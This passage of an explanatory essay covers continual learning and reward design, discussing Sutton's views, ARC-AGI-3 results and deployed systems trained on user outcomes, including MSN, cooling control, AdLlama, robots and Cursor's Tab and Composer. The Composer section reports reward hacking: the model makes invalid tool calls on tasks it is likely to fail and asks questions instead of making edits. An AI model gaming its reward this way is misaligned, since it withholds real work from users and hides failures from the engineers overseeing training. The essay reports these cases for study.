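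But developers have since added it by having models practise on tasks with graders. Patel raised this with Sutton, using the Mathematical Olympiad as an example. Sutton accepted that such a model is in some way given the goal of finding a proof. He treated mathematics as a special case, closer to "standard planning", because the consequences of assumptions can be computed, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

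Programming falls somewhere between the two. A coding agent can read a function and reason about it, but it may have to run the program to discover that a library behaves differently from its documentation. The reward for a passing test then depends on what happened when the program ran. In putting Sutton's case as strongly as he can, Patel concedes that people design these environments to teach skills they have chosen. But Sutton himself told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary, and gave winning at chess and a squirrel's getting nuts as examples. If so, a reward that an engineer picked can also give the agent a goal.

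So the criticism that language models have no goal is fair for a pretrained network but out of date for the models that companies release. Sutton's remaining point is that an agent that learns continually needs some way to tell, during its normal interactions, what was right. A model trained against graders has no grader when a customer asks for advice.

### Learning while in use

Patel centers his summary of Sutton's case on the claim that most of the computation that goes into a language model is spent running it after release, and that the model learns nothing from any of it. He gives no figures, but his point implies that current practice conflicts with the bitter lesson, because a method that improves only during training doesn't use most of the available computation to learn.

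Sutton connects this criticism with the big world hypothesis. Employees become useful because they encounter their own part of the world, including what their clients like rather than what the average person likes. Digital agents would have an advantage because one could learn something and the next could start with a copy of that knowledge. He expects this to matter much more than learning from people does. But he also warns that knowledge that another copy brings back could contain viruses or hidden goals that change the agent absorbing it.

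Patel wondered how an agent could learn from a job whose reward arrives ten years later, such as founding a company. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, one of the methods he is best known for. The agent learns whenever its value function *V*, the estimate of reward still to come, changes:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t).$$

Suppose a founder thinks the company has a 5 percent chance of a successful sale, then signs a large customer and raises the estimate to 8 percent. Leaving discounting aside, the temporal-difference error δ is immediately positive, so the decisions that won the customer are reinforced years before any sale. Karpathy doesn't find this a compelling account of how people manage such long projects. Sutton added that reward is only a small part of what an agent learns from, and that most of its knowledge would come from predicting what it will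 see next and noticing when it is wrong.

He said language models can't do this in any meaningful sense. They can answer a question about what a user might say next, but they "will not be surprised" by what the user does say, and won't change because of it. This is true of the weights of a model released in fixed form. Patel and Karpathy both object that it overlooks the context window. A model can try one approach to a problem, see that it isn't working and switch to another without a change to its weights. Karpathy also mentions the files in which coding agents keep notes between sessions.

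In his interview with Karpathy, Patel offered a calculation that may help explain why learning in context seems so much more flexible. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 0.07 bits of weight storage per token. When the model reads a token in its context, it uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for it, roughly 35 million times as much. More storage doesn't necessarily mean more understanding, and much of that memory may be redundant, but Karpathy agreed with the general picture. He compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory.

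But working memory runs out. Patel suggests letting a model decide when to fine-tune its own weights on something it has learned, and using reinforcement learning to teach it to do this well. He is agnostic about whether this would work, and says researchers have told him that simply training on everything the model observes doesn't work well. New training can also damage what the network learned earlier. Sutton's charge is therefore right about the models' weights, but wrong if he means that the models can't adapt at all.

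### Adapting to unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent adapts to something new. Its games use a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player gets a few keys, sometimes an undo or a click, and no instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then combine rules from the early levels to solve the later ones. ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

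For each level, the score compares the number of actions the agent took, *a*, with the number taken by a typical person who completed it, *h*:

$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person to complete a level scores 25 percent for that level. Later levels count for more, so an agent that matched a person's efficiency on the first level of a five-level game but completed no others would score 6.7 percent for the game. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model it tested, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent overall.

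In September Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model saves during a game. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent with the same harness.

Astra's play is hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that language models don't adjust to unexpected events. It kept notes on each game's rules, the positions of objects and its unfinished plans, in a shorthand it invented as it played. In a separate test where it could run code, it began one maze game by writing a program to find routes. It then wrote others to handle combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what it observed. This is the kind of world model that Sutton said was missing, one that makes predictions that can be proved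 wrong.

All of this learning took place outside the weights. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. ARC Prize later tested Astra with a similar setup, which it calls the Provider Adapter harness.

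| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and history summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The weights are the same across each row. If a model had stored what it learned about a game in its weights, discarding its reasoning would have done much less harm. Sutton wants an agent that gets better from one game to the next. The Standard harness keeps notes only within a game, so a good score doesn't show that the model would play its fiftieth game any better than its first. ARC Prize also points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of what an agent would encounter in a job.

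The scores also don't show which part of Astra's training produced the improvement. In its announcement, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't separate their effects. If most of the gain came from pretraining, it would count against Sutton's view of human data. If most of it came from reinforcement learning, it would fit his view that agents should learn by trying things, although Astra would have done so in environments that people had built.

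A third possibility is practice on similar games. ARC Prize suspects that this happened with its earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' correct code for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt never mentioned the code or the benchmark's name. To make such practice harder, *ARC-AGI-3* keeps the scored games private and deliberately unlike the public ones, but the paper warns that a developer could still generate large numbers of lookalike games and train on them. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so with Astra. OpenAI says that its harness settings don't specifically target the benchmark, but that doesn't cover the training data. Sutton had raised a more general form of this objection with Patel, saying that developers have fed language models so much that outsiders can only guess what a model already knew when it solved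 a problem.

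## Have deployed systems learned from measured outcomes?

Astra learned ARC Prize's games by trial and error, but people had designed those games to be learned. Systems whose rewards come from doing ordinary work are a fairer test of Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards. Companies have published results for systems that choose news stories, run cooling plants, write advertisements and fold laundry.

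### Choosing the news at MSN

The simplest of these systems solves a contextual bandit problem. It observes a situation (the context), takes one action and receives one reward, and its action has no effect on the next situation. Gazi and colleagues treat this as an episode with a horizon of one decision. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s, A = a],$$

with no later rewards to estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), a survey, ranks bandits as the most mature technique in the field.

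*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which used contextual bandits to arrange stories on the MSN homepage. The system selected one of the editors' chosen articles for the top of the page based on the reader's location and, for logged-in readers, their age and the topics they had clicked on before. It treated a click as the reward.

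When the service showed a reader a football story, it couldn't record whether they would have clicked on an election story instead. To learn about the alternatives, it chose the top article at random 33 percent of the time and otherwise followed its current policy. It waited ten minutes before learning from each choice, so that articles that attract fast clicks, such as clickbait, didn't gain an advantage. It deployed a new model every five minutes.

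MSN compared the service with the editors' ordering, which had beaten earlier attempts to use machine learning. In a two-week A/B test, the click rate rose by more than 25 percent in one segment of the page. It rose by 5.3 percent in another segment that gets ten times the traffic, a gain that Agarwal and colleagues consider more important. MSN made the service the default for logged-in readers in early 2016.

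They also measured what happens when learning stops, by training a policy on one day of MSN data and then not updating it. On the second day it achieved 73 percent of the click rate of a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day 46 percent. The fresher policy had the advantage of data about that day's stories, which learning during use should also provide. News goes out of date unusually fast, so most other systems would probably lose less if they stopped learning.

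Sometimes old logs contain enough data to learn a better policy. Microsoft's cloud division wanted to know how long to wait for an unresponsive machine before giving up on it. It had always waited ten minutes, so its logs showed what would have happened with any shorter wait. The researchers used these logs to estimate that a learned policy would cut wasted time by 19 percent. But once such a policy gives up on a machine after two minutes, nobody sees whether the machine would have recovered in the third, so the system has to start experimenting.

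### Cooling data centres and other buildings

DeepMind's work on cooling began with neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors in Google's data centres, which Evans and Gao describe in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016). Turning on the networks' recommendations at a live site cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent, and consumption went back up when the recommendations were turned off. At this stage, data centre managers decided whether to follow the recommendations, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

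The operators found this too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that a later version adjusted the cooling itself every five minutes, within limits that the operators set. Over nine months, its efficiency gain grew from 12 to about 30 percent, while its training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao credit the extra data. However, they compared the system with the data centres' past performance, not with another controller running at the same time, so changes in the weather or equipment may account for some of the gain.

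A later test had a better comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes work with Trane, which supplies building management systems, at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. The agent and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling system on alternate days. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. Over three months, the agent used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the saving in a typical building might be larger.

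The agent considered about 100,000 possible combinations of settings at each step. A group of neural networks predicted the consequences of each one, and the agent discarded any that seemed likely to break a limit. It usually chose from the rest by

$$a = \arg\min_a \; \big[\mu(a) + \alpha\,\sigma(a)\big],$$

where μ is the networks' average prediction of energy use, σ measures how much they disagree, and α sets how much the disagreement matters. Unfamiliar settings therefore looked worse than familiar ones. On occasional exploratory steps the sign of σ flipped, which made the agent more likely to try settings it knew little about.

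This experimentation mattered because Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so many of the settings in the old logs hardly ever changed. A network trained on those logs could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the load while ignoring the settings, which made it useless for choosing them. Luo and colleagues therefore preferred data from days when their own agent was in control, although each day supplied only about 300 examples.

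The researchers retrained the agent every day, so it did learn throughout the experiment. Its savings grew over time, but the researchers offer three possible explanations: the agent had more data, engineers fixed software during the test, and the autumn weather left more room for improvement. To separate these, they would have had to run different versions of the agent side by side for longer than the experiment lasted.

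### Training an advertising model on clicks

Meta has a tool that suggests alternative wordings for an advertiser's text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the language model behind it, AdLlama, on how past advertisements had performed. They used cases in which an advertiser had tried several human-written texts with the same image and audience. From pairs of these texts they trained a reward model *r*, which estimates the probability that text *a* will get a higher click rate than text *b* as

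$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

They then used reinforcement learning to make AdLlama write text that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for excessive length.

No Facebook user saw any of the text that AdLlama wrote during this training. The reward model had learned from real consequences, but its scores were predictions made before anyone could click, so they weren't grounded rewards in Silver and Sutton's sense.

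For ten weeks in early 2024, the researchers randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected examples. The click rate was about 3.3 percent with AdLlama and 3.1 percent with the other model, a relative increase of 6.7 percent (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from just under 1 percent to about 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations of their advertisements. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may have come from having more variations to choose from.

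AdLlama didn't learn during the ten-week experiment. Jiang and colleagues describe their method as a single round of offline reinforcement learning, and suggest as a next step feeding the results of AI-written advertisements back into training. The experiment shows that training on previously logged outcomes can improve a language model, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn while in use.

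### Why a click can be the wrong goal

Clicks are a grounded reward, but most advertisers want something else, such as sales. The number of purchases per view is the click rate multiplied by the share of clicks that lead to a purchase, and AdLlama's training rewarded only the click rate.

Suppose an accurate advertisement gets 3,100 clicks from 100,000 views, and 5 percent of the people who click buy something, which makes 155 sales. An exaggerated version gets 3,300 clicks from the same number of views, but more people are disappointed by what they find and only 4 percent buy, which makes 132 sales. The reward is 6 percent higher, but sales are 15 percent lower. There is no evidence that this happened with AdLlama, but the click rate wouldn't have shown it.

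Jiang and colleagues accept that clicks are a proxy, but they chose clicks because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is very noisy. In the example above, measuring the purchase rate as precisely as the click rate would take about twenty times as many views. Even a purchase isn't the final outcome, since the buyer may return the product or regret it a year later. The closer a measurement comes to what people actually want, the fewer results it gives to learn from and the longer they take to arrive.

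MSN dealt with this by also tracking measures it wasn't training on. While clicks increased, visits per reader and the average length of a visit stayed the same or improved. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that clicks agreed with longer-term goals "in this case". That is reassuring, but these are all measures of how much people use the site, so they wouldn't show whether readers were better informed.

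Even energy use is an unsafe reward by itself, because an agent that only minimized it would turn the cooling off. A set of 59 constraints on the agent's settings and 24 on what happened in the plant prevented this. People had to write all of these, which was hard because facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable but couldn't list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of the limits were so tight that Trane's controller broke them too. Much of what the buildings' managers wanted was therefore in the constraints rather than in the metered reward.

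### Robots that practise

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent closer to the kind that Silver and Sutton have in mind. The model, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, controls a pair of robotic arms using camera images and an instruction in words. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, then practised folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. During some attempts, a person could take control of the arms to correct a mistake.

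After each attempt, people judged whether it had succeeded. The reward at step *t* was

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the attempt ends in success} \\ -C & \text{if it ends in failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

where *C* is a large number, so the robot does best by succeeding quickly. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain. Suppose it estimates that folding a shirt will take another 1,000 steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 900. The robot has made 100 steps of progress in 50, so its advantage is +50, or one second at the robot's 50 steps per second. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the training data mark the action with the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise with "Advantage: negative". The model learns to imitate good and bad actions under their respective labels, and in use it always gets the positive one. Human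 corrections count as positive automatically.

On espresso making and a varied laundry task, this practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts, shared between four robots, increased successes per hour by 50 percent without any human corrections. Corrections are most useful for large mistakes, and the robot's own attempts can improve finer points such as speed. In box assembly, however, successes per hour fell after the first round of practice, then doubled after the second.

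The finished system made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging. But while it was learning, people had to score its attempts, step in when it went wrong and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues collected a batch of attempts, retrained the model and repeated the process, so the robot didn't learn in real time. *ExToken* (2026), a later robotics paper, classes their method as offline reinforcement learning. Each round of retraining started from the original pretrained weights, because this prevented the model from drifting, so experience carried over between rounds in the dataset rather than in the weights.

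### How far these results extend

| System | Time between decisions | Wait for the reward | Cost of a typical mistake | Learning during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN news | A fraction of a second | Up to 10 minutes | A dull headline | New model every 5 minutes |
| Cooling at Luo and colleagues' two sites | 5 minutes | 5 minutes, plus any delayed effects | Some wasted electricity | Daily retraining |
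| AdLlama | Whenever an advertiser asks | Until enough people have seen the text | A suggestion the advertiser can reject | None |
| Physical Intelligence's robot | 1/50 of a second | The end of the attempt, within about 10 minutes | A badly folded shirt and a person's time | Retraining after hundreds of attempts |

All of these systems had a narrow goal, results that could be measured fairly soon, and mistakes that did little harm. They were also successes that their own developers chose to publish. Agarwal and colleagues say that failed deployments of this kind of system usually go unpublished, so the published cases show that learning from outcomes can work, but not how often it does.

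MSN's system learned the most continuously and was also the simplest. Its model was linear, meaning that it added up weighted features of the reader and the article. The two large pretrained models learned in batches or only once. Cost may partly explain this difference, and four cases are too few to establish a rule, but none of them shows a large general model improving continuously during use.

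None of the systems pursued a long-term goal either. The MSN service and AdLlama treated every choice as separate. The robot planned over several minutes, and then someone reset the table. The cooling agent is the best example of a stream, since no one could reset the building or the weather. But Luo and colleagues did not let it control the order in which the chillers turn on and off, the one decision that would have required it to plan weeks ahead, because the consequences took so much longer to appear than those of the other settings.

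An agent that works closely with one person would also have less freedom to experiment. Gazi and colleagues discuss health apps that learn when to send someone a notification. These apps get few chances to learn from each person, the person's needs change, and badly timed messages may make them delete the app. MSN, in contrast, could choose a third of its top stories at random because readers could scroll past a dull one.

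## How does a coding product retrain a model on its users' behaviour?

A programmer can ignore a bad code suggestion almost as easily as an MSN reader can scroll past a dull headline, so coding products have some room to experiment on their users. Cursor has done so with two models. Tab is a small, fast model that predicts the programmer's next edit. Composer is a much larger model that carries out whole requests as an agent.

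### Deciding when to show a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). If the model is confident enough, the editor displays its suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what the programmer will do next, because nothing in the code reveals it yet. It is better to show nothing in those cases, since wrong suggestions are distracting.

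A coding assistant can use a separate filter to decide when to show a suggestion. Jain cites Parth Thakkar, who found in 2022 that GitHub's assistant, Copilot, used a small statistical model to compute a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15 percent, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted its Tab model to learn to make this decision itself, so that the decision could draw on what the model had already learned about code.

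Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. It can set the reward to

$$R = \begin{cases} +0.75 & \text{if the programmer accepts the suggestion} \\ -0.25 & \text{if the programmer rejects it} \\ 0 & \text{if Tab shows nothing.} \end{cases}$$

If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

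$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.25, so a model that maximises the reward will show those suggestions and no others, without having to output an estimate of *p*. The same method works for any threshold τ, with a reward of 1 − τ for acceptance and −τ for rejection.

Cursor can measure how often users accept suggestions, but it has to set the threshold by judging how annoying a rejected suggestion is. At 25 percent, three rejections cancel out one acceptance. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code to suggest more edits.

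### Turning reactions into new weights

In the simplified version, Tab faces a contextual bandit problem like MSN's, but its policy is a neural network that writes code, so Cursor needs a way to work out how each weight should change. It uses the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\big].$$

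*J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the user's code, and *a* is what Tab did, which may be nothing. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to adjust the weights θ. For each recorded action, the training program finds the adjustment that would make the action more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and then averages the results over all the actions. Accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely. Cursor needs to observe the reward, but it doesn't need a formula for how programmers decide what to accept.

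A toy case shows how this works. Suppose that in one kind of situation Tab shows a suggestion with probability *q*, and that a single weight controls *q* through the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. The gradient is then

$$q\,(1-q)\,(p - 0.25).$$

If programmers would accept 40 percent of these suggestions, the gradient is positive and Tab will show them more often, but if they would accept only 10 percent, it is negative. The gradient also shrinks as *q* approaches zero. At *q* = 0.01 it is about 25 times smaller than at *q* = 0.5, because Tab rarely shows the suggestion and so collects few reactions to it. If programmers later began to want the suggestion, Tab would be slow to adjust. A real network shares its weights across situations, so training on other situations may partly make up for this.

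Cursor needs fresh data because the formula averages over actions drawn from the current policy, and every update changes the policy. Suppose the old version showed a certain suggestion 80 percent of the time and the new one shows it 20 percent of the time. The old records contain that suggestion four times too often, so their average is no longer the right gradient. Developers can reweight old records to correct for this, but the result gets noisier the more the two versions differ. Cursor instead releases the new version and sees how programmers react to it.

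Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jain described the system. At 400 million requests a day, two hours would bring in about 33 million, though many would lead to no suggestion. According to Jain, most other language model providers release a new model every few months.

### Fewer interruptions for the same number of accepted suggestions

Jain reports that the resulting model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28 percent higher accept rate. Multiplying the two gives 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The improvement is in the number they rejected. The size of that improvement depends on the old accept rate, which Cursor hasn't published. If it was 25 percent, the figures would be:

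| Model | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Tab | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| New Tab | 790 | 253 | 537 |

Rejections would have fallen by 28 percent. With an old accept rate of 40 percent, they would have fallen by 36 percent.

This calculation assumes that the 28 percent is a relative increase. If the accept rate had instead risen by 28 percentage points, from 25 to 53 percent, programmers would have accepted 419 suggestions instead of 253. It also assumes that both models ran in the same number of similar situations, and it counts a one-word suggestion the same as a ten-line one. Jain doesn't explain how Cursor compared the models or give any measure of uncertainty.

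The result fits the purpose of the reward, which was to make Tab better at judging when not to make a suggestion. But a filter like Copilot's could also have cut rejections. Jain doesn't compare the two approaches, so the figures don't show how much Cursor gained by retraining the model instead of filtering its output.

### An open version without live users

A month later, the team behind RLinf, an open framework for reinforcement learning, built its own version of the system. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a modified version of Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The assistant records a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass. A separate program turns these records into rewards, updates the model and sends the new weights back to the service.

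The team couldn't use GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, because each live request produces one suggestion and one reaction. It used a simplified version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation) that leaves out the second network, which normally estimates how much reward to expect. This makes training noisier, but PPO limits how far each update can change the model, which keeps a few unusual reactions from changing it too much.

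The team didn't have enough real users to test this, so it had the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 score each completion from 0 to 10. The team used about 4,000 Python examples with a piece of code missing from the middle, 3,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Training raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.53 to 6.90 on the test examples. A model from the same family with 32 billion parameters scored 6.55 without this training.

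These results show that the software works and that a small model can learn to score well with this particular judge. The larger model hadn't been trained in the same way, so the comparison favours the small one. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model can decide when to show no suggestion, the decision that mattered most for Tab, because the model had to complete every example. RLinf plans A/B tests with real users but reports no results.

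### From user events to a new Composer

Composer's task is harder than Tab's because one request can lead to dozens of actions, and the user's reaction may come much later than a press of the Tab key. Suppose the programmer with the overcharging checkout page asks Composer to fix it. The editor records what happens to Composer's changes and what the programmer does next, and sends these events to Cursor's servers. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor combines them with events from other users, covering billions of tokens in each cycle, and converts them into rewards. The training program then calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights.

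The updated model has to pass a set of tests before anyone uses it. One of them is CursorBench, which is based on coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. It measures code quality and efficiency as well as correctness. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the typical CursorBench task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. The tests should catch an update that makes Composer worse at the kind of work Cursor's engineers do, but they are less likely to catch harm to users who work very differently.

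If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the checkpoint. Composer 2, released in March 2026, has about a trillion parameters, so sending the servers a complete copy every time would be slow. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that each round of training leaves many weights unchanged, so the trainer can send only the differences. These may be 20 times smaller than the full model, and the servers running the model pause for about 30 seconds to load them. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in the same interview that Cursor also uses this system for live training.

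Cassano wouldn't discuss the reward in detail. He said only that Cursor looks for signs that the user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced.

### Small improvements in an A/B test

Cursor tested live training on Composer 1.5, the version before Composer 2. The test covered people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. Jackson and colleagues report three changes:

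| Measure | Change | What Cursor leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% | How long an edit has to last |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | How Cursor identifies dissatisfaction |
| Latency | −10.3% | Whether the model took fewer steps, wrote less or ran faster |

All three changes are in the direction Cursor wanted. To test its harness, Cursor uses a similar measure, "Keep Rate", which is the fraction of the agent's proposed edits that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. An edit can remain because it is good or because nobody has looked at it closely.

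Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test, the starting values or any confidence intervals. They also don't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10 percent of requests originally led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13 percent would bring this to 9.69 percent, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to 6.87 percent. Cursor would need roughly 140,000 requests in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the relative fall at the 5 percent significance level. It may well have had that many, but outsiders can't check.

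The test also doesn't show whether live training was a better use of computing power than more training in simulation. Finding out would require a third group of users, using a version of Composer that had received extra simulated training instead of live training.

### Two mistakes in Composer's reward

Jackson and colleagues trace two cases of reward hacking to mistakes in how Cursor set up Composer's reward. The first mistake was to discard any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because an invalid call kept the failure out of the training data.

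Policy-gradient training could cause this even though Cursor never rewarded a broken call. If success earns +1 and failure −1, and Composer fails 80 percent of the time on some type of task, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average. Training then makes genuine attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, something else has to become more likely, and broken calls were an option that training never penalised. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and treating them as negative examples.

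The second mistake was in how the reward treated edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid the penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, which Jackson and colleagues don't specify, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and adjusted the reward until the editing rate stabilised.

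Tab's reward is also zero when it does nothing, but there it works as Cursor intended. Zero is reasonable for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion just carries on typing. It is too high for an agent that has been given a task. If a programmer asks an agent to fix the checkout page and it responds with a question whose answer is obvious, the page is still broken.

In both cases, Cursor's engineers had to recognise the problem and decide what the reward should have been. The data from users' behaviour didn't show that a broken call was a failure or how many questions were too many.

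### One attempt per request

Composer gets only one attempt at each live request, so Cursor can't tell from a single complaint whether Composer did badly or the task was too hard for any attempt to succeed. Averaging over many requests helps, which is one reason each update needs so much data.

Cassano calls live training "pretty inefficient" at present. In simulation, the model keeps making new attempts while the trainer processes earlier ones, and Cursor accepts that some of the data will be slightly out of date. Its live training is fully on-policy, meaning that it uses only data from the latest version of the model, so the trainer has to wait for users to react to that version. The trainer's chips are idle for much of that time.

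Cassano also points out that people won't use a poor model, so it would get no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches Composer to reason and call tools in simulation, and starts live training only when the model is good enough to release. Dzhulgakov calls live training the "cherry on top", though Cassano hopes it will one day be a larger part of the training.

Longer tasks will change the trade-off again. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and check in with the user every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, since the user will be judging a finished piece of work. Cursor has been trying to shorten its cycle, but Cassano expects that it will eventually have to lengthen it. When the user gives a single judgment on several hours of work, it is also harder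 to tell which of the agent's decisions made the result good or bad.

Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Live data would suit this because they come from the people the model is meant to serve. But a single organisation produces far fewer requests than all of Cursor's users together, and the signal is noisy, so each update would probably take longer.

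### Later Composer models and GitHub Copilot

Cursor continued live training after releasing Composer 2. Cassano said in the Sequoia interview, a few weeks after the launch, that the company was shipping new versions every few hours. But the *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes the model's progress to further pretraining on code and to reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on CursorBench, up from 44.2 percent for Composer 1.5. This gain can't be compared directly with the A/B results, but it fits Dzhulgakov's view that live training makes final refinements to a model that is already good.

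It is less clear whether Cursor kept training on live use with Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, credits larger-scale training, harder artificial tasks and a method that inserts written hints where the model went wrong, but doesn't mention live training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an outside account, also describes reinforcement learning in a simulated harness. Neither account confirms or rules out updates from live use after release.

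Cursor has since used its records in another way, by training on old logs. Its *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. The reinforcement learning that followed took place in environments that engineers and groups of agents had built. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. Neither mentions rewards from live users. Cursor has said that it will keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size, so it could still use the faster cycle on those.

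GitHub also learns from how people use Copilot, though its published descriptions are closer to batch retraining. It has used reinforcement learning and frequent model updates to improve the feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. The reward came from a grader that GitHub designed to judge the quality of suggested edits. For ordinary code completion, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12 percent higher acceptance rate and 20 percent more characters that users accepted and kept. The second measure is useful because a programmer may accept a suggestion and then delete most of it.

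In explaining its policy on interaction data, GitHub says it first trained on public data and hand-written code samples, then added records of how Microsoft employees used Copilot. Acceptance rates then rose in several programming languages, though GitHub doesn't say by how much. It now also wants to train on records from participating outside users, including the suggestions they accept or modify, which it expects will improve the model for a wider range of work.

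## Can a model learn from what users say next?

When a programmer rejects a suggestion, the log records the rejection but not what they wanted instead. A written reply often contains that information. If the programmer with the checkout bug tells the agent that it should have stored prices in whole cents, turning the message into a reward of −1 discards the suggested fix. Several groups have tried to train models on the content of replies as well.

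### Rephrased requests and early chatbots

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, was an early case. If Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and can't find the artist, some customers give up, but others repeat the request more clearly until it plays Imagine Dragons. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, describe a system that looked for such sequences in three months of logs from millions of customers. A session counted as a failure if the customer interrupted Alexa or gave up after an error, and otherwise as a success. The system replaced request *s* with request *t* when

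$$P(\text{success} \mid t)\sum_{n \ge 0} P^{(n)}(t \mid s) \;>\; P(\text{success} \mid s),$$

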